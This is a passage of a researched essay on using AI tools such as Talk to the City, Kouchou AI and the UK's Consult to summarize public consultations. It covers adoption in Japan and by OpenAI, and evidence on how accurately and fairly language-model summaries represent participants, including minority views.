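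The new team first tested its approach publicly in August 2025. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

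OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Model Spec. It adopted some, put off others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. The adopted proposals changed a document that OpenAI uses to train its models, while Recursive Public could show no comparable effect.

But the participants had much less freedom than those in Recursive Public, who could put forward any statement they liked, though no decision depended on the result. Here, OpenAI chose the requests and the possible answers in advance. Its staff decided which proposals to adopt, and they were less likely to accept changes to the more fundamental rules. They did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

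The team has since published more of the data. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests. Some criteria were supplied in advance, and the same participants wrote the rest. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion is that the model should give both sides. In a follow-up study, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Researchers can now read why people preferred an answer, which a ranking alone would not show. They still have to decide whose reasons should count, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their shorter, tidier version of the data often reflects the dominant views in the group.

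In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment. That October it reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Judging how lasting the public's influence was would require checking whether the changes from 2025 survived the rewrite. The studies of 2025 and 2026 relied on rankings and written criteria, not on Polis or Talk to the City. OpenAI continued with the general idea behind its grants, but there is little sign that it adopted Talk to the City.

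### Japan: from a campaign to city hall

Talk to the City spread furthest in Japan, under the name "broad listening". The term is meant as the reverse of broadcasting, with many people speaking and one office listening. Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old AI engineer who ran for governor of Tokyo in the summer of 2024, made it known.

On 13 May Anno contacted Nishio, the Japanese user who had found the tool hard to install, after reading a Japanese translation of *Plurality*, a book on technology and democracy by Tang and the economist Glen Weyl. Nishio introduced Anno to Haruyuki Seki, who soon brought up Talk to the City. In *Late May 2024, a turbulent time*, Nishio admits having seen someone else try it and thinking it looked like too much trouble. By the end of the month, Nishio had run it on 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people, taken from a government consultation on AI and copyright. Anno published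 a first report on 12 June, about reactions to the campaign, and another on 15 June, about issues before the Tokyo assembly. Nishio's *Broad Listening, TTTC, Digital Democracy, and Plurality* gives both dates.

These reports drew on what people were already saying, so nobody had to fill in a form. The campaign had other tools for two-way contact. A chatbot called "AI Anno" answered questions about the candidate's plans, and supporters in their sixties to nineties were among those who tried it, according to the diary page *日記2024-06-25* (2024). The campaign also put AI-written opinions on Polis for people to vote on. Anno kept the manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to one another's files, and accepted changes from the public there. People can therefore see on GitHub how a suggestion changed the manifesto. A map of opinions may have influenced the candidate's thinking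 without leaving such a record.

Nishio records in *The TV didn't cover it for a second* that Anno faced 55 other candidates and complained that the media paid little attention to newcomers. Yuriko Koike, the sitting governor, won. Anno came fifth with roughly 155,000 votes, a good result for an unknown candidate without a party. We can learn almost nothing about broad listening from this result, because voters may have liked Anno's ideas, youth or technical skill.

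Events after the election are better evidence that people in government wanted the method. In November 2024 Anno became an adviser on broad listening to GovTech Tokyo, the body that supports the city's digital work. The appointment was announced at Governor Koike's press conference, so her administration was taking up a rival's idea. From 22 November to 13 December the city invited people to say what they wanted Tokyo to be like in the 2050s. They could reply by mail, email or online form, or on X with a hashtag, as the slides for the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *東京都 知事記者会見* (2024) show.

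The city analysed 27,915 opinions with Talk to the City and other methods. On 31 January 2025 it announced that it had updated its long-term strategy "on the basis of" the analysis, as Nishio puts it in *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*. Of these cases, this comes closest to a government decision that resulted from a Talk to the City report. But "on the basis of" could mean that officials added a goal they would never have thought of, or that they quoted the public in support of goals they already had. To tell which, one would need the strategy before and after the update, with the reason for each change.

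Japanese developers then built their own version, Kouchou AI (広聴AI), using Talk to the City as a reference and adapting the design to the way Japanese councils and politicians work. The name comes from the Japanese word for hearing the public's views. In March 2025 Anno announced that the code was available as part of the Digital Democracy 2030 project. Staff who aren't programmers can upload a spreadsheet, which removes the difficulty that had put Nishio off. In *public information AI*, Nishio quotes Anno's list of planned features, which included a defence against "majority attack", an attempt to swamp a consultation with one view. That is a sensible concern for a tool that counts opinions, particularly when people can submit one with a hashtag.

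Prefectures have begun to try it. Iwate Prefecture's *県民の多様な声の可視化をAIで支援する『ブロードリスニング』の検証結果について* describes a trial, run with help from a consulting company, on comments the prefecture already had from workshops about happiness and from schoolchildren. Using old comments is a cheap and safe way to test the software, but it gave the people who wrote them no new say. Hiroshima's AI lab gave Kouchou AI a chapter in its report for 2025, next to projects on predicting slope collapses and detecting water leaks (江盛, 大島 and colleagues, in *2025年度 AIラボ年次報告書*). Officials there evidently see it as one more office technology to try, which may be a better sign for its future than enthusiasm during a campaign.

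Anno has moved into national politics and was leading the party Team Mirai in October 2026, when *チームみらい安野氏「サイバー攻撃能力の高いAIモデルが拡散」* (ITmedia AI+, 2026) reported Anno's warnings about AI and cyberattacks. Broad listening therefore has an advocate in national politics as well as users in local government.

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who like the method. Two months after the election, Anno asked Nishio what Talk to the City still lacked. Nishio replied that people had looked at a chart full of dots but had nowhere to meet, discuss it or write down what they thought, so the best they could do was post on Twitter and hope someone noticed. In *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization*, Nishio wants people to have a place for better discussion after they see the map. The Tokyo campaign was a way of listening to people but hardly deliberation,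 because it made a map without the kind of discussion that Taiwan's AI Academy held before making its own.

Another critic, who posts as maronkouhou and works on similar services commercially, doubted that technology should be used to shorten the democratic process at all. In a comment collected by Nishio in *Linquitous*, the critic argued that democracy's problems also lie in how a process is designed and how much it lets people take part. Tokyo's consultation is a fair example. Even if the software had processed ten times as many opinions, residents would still have had three weeks to send them in and no part in writing the strategy.

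### Following an opinion to a decision

Wendy Hsueh, who works with Taiwan's digital ministry, told Turan and the others planning the workshops that a public discussion has to be linked back to government policy, or it becomes an "invalid discussion". Tang mostly agreed, but thought a consultation was still worth something if opposing groups came to trust each other more. Some of these projects may have succeeded by Tang's standard, although nobody seems to have measured trust before and after. Only Tokyo's project plausibly met Hsueh's standard, and there is little evidence that it did.

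It is fairly clear that people can use the tool and want it. Within about two years, a ministry, a think tank, a candidate and a city government chose to work with it, and Japanese programmers thought the idea good enough to rebuild. But organizations also adopt technology because it is new, cheap or good for their image. Organizers write most of the accounts of these projects, and a consultation that produced an unreadable report, or one that officials ignored, is less likely to be written up.

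American regulators received more than twenty million submissions on net neutrality, the question of whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Turan asked what it could mean for an agency to say that it had read them and taken them into account, and wanted decision-makers to credit the original idea behind a change. Officials could add a step to the chain from quotation to claim by publishing, for each main claim, what the government changed because of it or why it changed nothing. OpenAI came close to this in 2025 when it separated the proposals it had adopted from those it had not.

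Such a record would show whether the public had changed a decision. Finding out whether the change improved the decision would take longer and require comparing it with similar decisions officials made without the tool.

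## How accurate and how fair the summaries are

The AI Objectives Institute's most detailed test of Talk to the City used interviews with 12 people in Michigan, 10 of whom had been in prison. In summer 2023, interviewers recorded about eight hours of video, asking participants about problems in their communities and possible solutions. Talk to the City extracted 529 claims for a report called Heal Michigan, and each participant checked the claims from their own interview. They flagged 26, or 4.91%. Fifteen were duplicates or claims they wanted removed for other reasons, seven were inaccurate, and four were under the wrong topic.

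The people who gave the interviews are the best judges of what they meant. The review found seven inaccurate claims, only 1.3% of the total, and none that the model had made up. Turan and McKenzie, who used GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, say this was better than they had expected.

The share of claims flagged varied widely between participants. Six flagged none, while the other six flagged 26 of 304 (8.6%), including one who flagged 5 of 37 (13.5%). Either the model did better on the interviews with no flags or those participants read less carefully, and the published table doesn't show which.

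The institute also gives a "revised error rate" of 2.84%, which is the share of the 529 claims that staff deleted after the review. They corrected 11 of the flagged claims and removed the other 15. Because those 15 claims are no longer in the report, the figure doesn't measure the errors that remain in it.

A more serious problem is that participants reviewed only what the model had extracted. One woman described being unable to find housing after leaving prison, despite doing everything right. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the street, and repaired it over several years until the owner signed it over to her. Every version of the report left this story out of the quotations about housing. The omission couldn't count as an error in the review, because a claim such as "there needs to be better access to housing" is accurate. But Silent Cry, the activist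 group behind the project, wanted lawmakers to understand what these people had lived through, and the story would probably have helped more with that than the claim did.

No human analyst worked through the same eight hours of video, so we don't know whether a person would have kept the story or made fewer mistakes. In May 2024 the AI Objectives Institute was still working on a comparison with simpler software. Twelve long interviews are also a poor guide to how the tool handles thousands of short comments. The institute said that up to 10% of the extracted opinions across all its reports so far were redundant or misfiled. In Michigan, participants flagged at most 19 claims, or 3.6%, for those reasons.

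### What readers can check in the quotations

The quotations that Talk to the City attaches to each claim help readers catch some kinds of error much more than others. One version of the report on Taiwan's AI workshops included the claim that technology might reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital. One quotation under it was about whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital visits by patients, and another was about whether technology would reduce the number of people who accompany patients. The claim conflated these two points, as anyone who reads both quotations can see. Turan and McKenzie advise users to look for conflation more than for invented claims.

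Conflation is hard to avoid when a report has to be short. For the Taiwan report, the institute allowed up to ten subtopics per topic, and the model used all ten. Two of them were "Workshop and Discussion" and "Workshop Experience", which a skimming reader would struggle to tell apart. A lower limit would have made the report easier to read but pushed the model to merge ideas that overlap only in part. The institute kept the long version because its readers didn't need a brief one. A minister with ten minutes to read might well prefer a shorter version, though it would contain more conflation.

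Quotations also help readers find duplicates, misfiled claims and badly chosen words. In Michigan the model used the word "convict", which went against the community's norms. Turan and McKenzie warn that safety training may lead a model to soften angry or offensive opinions, but they did not measure how often this happens. A reader can check for it by comparing the claim with the speaker's own words.

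But if the model leaves out the angry remark, there is nothing to compare. The same goes for the story of the abandoned house, and for any subject missing from the list of topics. Quotations can also be too short to convey the reasoning behind a claim, as they often were in the Mina Foundation's trial. Some need background that the report doesn't supply, such as the meaning of "good time credits" (time off a sentence for good behaviour).

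Links to source comments help catch errors only if someone opens them. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a different tool, which combined residents' comments on school boundaries into 124 first-person stories with links to the original comments. Over four months and 2,183 sessions, only 12% of users opened the links, though many interviewees said they valued them. Links may still make a report more trustworthy if a few critics or journalists check them, but organizers shouldn't assume that ordinary readers will.

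### Do summaries neglect minority views?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), the largest of these experiments, tested 18 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 3,000 opinions from Americans. It did not test Talk to the City. Ten groups of 300 people each answered one question, on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and how AI had changed their lives. The models then summarized between 10 and 300 of the answers at a time.

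To evaluate the summaries, the researchers recruited another 4,500 people. Each wrote an opinion on the question, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, which scored all the other summaries from 0 to 1.

The researchers defined minority views in two ways. First, they asked 1,000 new people whether their opinion on tariffs differed from that of most Americans, and asked another 1,000 the same about AI. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Second, they used software to find answers with unusual meanings. Across all ten questions, these answers scored about 0.036 lower than the others. When they picked groups of the same size at random, the difference was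 only about 0.001, so small group size doesn't explain the gap.

A gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points on the five-point scale that the human raters used, and 0.08 is about 0.6. These differences are modest but were consistent. For unusual answers, the average gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, large or small. This suggests that a stronger model won't automatically close the gap, though developers have released several generations of models since. Small and colleagues had warned of this risk in 2023, when they considered using language models with Polis.

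The two definitions picked out groups that overlapped by less than 10%. Some of the people who felt in the minority had said ordinary things, such as that they needed more data before judging the tariffs. One of the unusual answers came from a person who used AI for help with fermenting kombucha. A summary for policymakers can fairly leave out some opinions, including that one. Neither definition singles out the people a government should worry about most, such as a small group that a policy would harm.

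The judge model is another reason for caution, because its scores correlated only moderately with people's individual ratings. The correlation was about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. If the judge is worse at detecting an unusual opinion in a summary than a common one, some of the gap may come from the judge's errors.

Scores also rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The order of the opinions seems not to matter. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among the problems found in its introduction, but the test in its appendix, on GPT-5 mini and a Qwen model with up to 1,000 opinions, showed no consistent effect.

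Talk to the City may avoid part of the problem with large inputs, because the model doesn't process an unusual answer alongside 299 others when it extracts claims. Such an answer could still be overlooked when the model drafts the list of topics from all the answers together. The tool can also lose a story from a small set, as it did with the abandoned house in a set of just 12 interviews.

Summaries may be especially likely to lose personal stories. *DOCKET* (2026) tested language models that write comments on American regulations. Claims from experience made up only 0.8% of what the models wrote. 60% of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's. Writing a comment is a different task from summarizing one, so this is only weak evidence about summaries, but it fits what happened in Michigan.

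### Different models find different themes

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave 1,260 public comments to four newer models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium. The comments were about a rule on which foods American shops must stock if they accept SNAP, the federal benefit that helps people on low incomes buy food. On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves, each model correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule 91% to 96% of the time.

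The models' labels agreed much less on what people were arguing. When each model could label the main argument in its own words, all four labels agreed for only 1.4% of the comments. One convenience-store worker wrote that a minimum number of items on display would make fresh food spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled this "small store burden" and Gemini "Inventory waste", while Llama and Mistral both labelled it as small business impact. All of these labels are reasonable, and some of the disagreement probably comes from wording alone.

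The researchers then made the models choose from 17 categories written by experts, so differences in wording couldn't explain any disagreement. All four models still agreed on only 30% of the comments. Their accuracy on themes, again judged by the researchers' own labels, ranged from 41% for Mistral to 70% for Gemini. However, when a comment makes several arguments, a label that differs from the researchers' isn't always wrong.

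This matters for Talk to the City because its 2024 version lets a model choose the topics. An organizer who switches models might get a report with a different outline from the same comments, even if neither outline contains a false sentence. In this experiment, changing the model affected the themes more than rewording the prompt did, so an organizer who publishes the prompts should also name the exact model.

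### Comparison with human analysts

The best comparison with human analysts comes from Consult, a tool that the British government built for its own consultations. Like the 2024 version of Talk to the City, it first produces a list of themes and then has a language model assign each response to them. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injections. They work for the government unit that built Consult, so the test isn't independent, but they published enough detail for others to question their conclusions.

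Six experts divided the responses among themselves and corrected the themes Consult had assigned. They made no changes for 60% of responses, and Consult's average F1 score was 0.76. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed themes and wrong ones. If an expert assigns two themes to a response and the software finds only one of them, that response scores 0.67. In an earlier test on another consultation, two human reviewers had scored 0.81 against each other.

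These numbers probably overstate Consult's accuracy. The experts saw its answer before giving their own, and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response, so they may have accepted some choices they wouldn't have made themselves. Makinson and colleagues consider the ranking of themes more important than exact counts, and say the corrections had a negligible effect on it. That is mostly true, but on one question the corrections swapped the top two themes, and on four others one theme moved four or five places.

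Consult missed themes more often than it assigned them wrongly. The experts added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times. They also marked 14% of responses "Other", meaning the person gave a reason that wasn't on the list. Consult used that label only 47 times, while the experts used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where the experts added "Other", they were replacing Consult's label "No Reason Given".

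The software was only partly to blame. Consult had first produced a longer list of themes and then condensed it, and the experts revised the result. Looking back, the experts thought that the longer list had covered most of the "Other" responses and that they should have changed the original themes less. Human review can therefore remove themes raised by a minority as well as save them.

Consult did better on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, who scored 0.74 against each other. Sorting the responses took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Because people also disagree about themes, a model shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with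 any one analyst. But a single model can repeat the same mistake across all the responses, whereas two experts who disagree may make different mistakes.

Members of the water team also read the responses from "stakeholders" in detail themselves, to make sure the team had considered their views thoroughly. That was sensible, but it may be unfair to have people read organizations' responses closely while leaving most of the public's responses to software.

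### Which remedies work?

There is direct evidence from Talk to the City for asking participants to approve their own claims. In Michigan, this uncovered 26 problems, and staff corrected or removed every one. Each person had about 44 claims to check, which is reasonable for someone who has given a long interview. A city with tens of thousands of comments could instead ask a random sample of people to check their claims. Before showing them the report, it could also ask what they most wanted officials to hear, then check whether the report includes it. That might have caught the missing story about the house.

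Comparing every report with a full human analysis would use up much of the time the software saves. In *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) estimate that a thorough analysis of one online dialogue typically takes dozens of hours. Comparing only a sample would take less time, and the test would be fairer if the analysts chose their themes before seeing the software's. The Scottish experts wanted to stop checking every response once they had more confidence in the results.

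Publishing the prompts and data lets outsiders repeat the analysis, and Talk to the City already lets users export the data behind a report. Najera and colleagues suggest also running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. In a trial with 40 comments, a human reader changed 21 labels after seeing the models' suggestions, and nine of the new labels were ones that neither the models nor the reader had first proposed. This shows that disagreement can lead a reader to reconsider, but the researchers had only one reader and did not measure whether the new labels were better.

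Some remedies reduce one kind of error by increasing another. Overney and colleagues had a model assign themes to each comment three times and kept only the themes that came up all three times. This removes many wrong themes, but it also drops correct ones that the model found only once or twice. An organizer more worried about leaving people out could instead keep any theme that appears even once and have a person check the extras.
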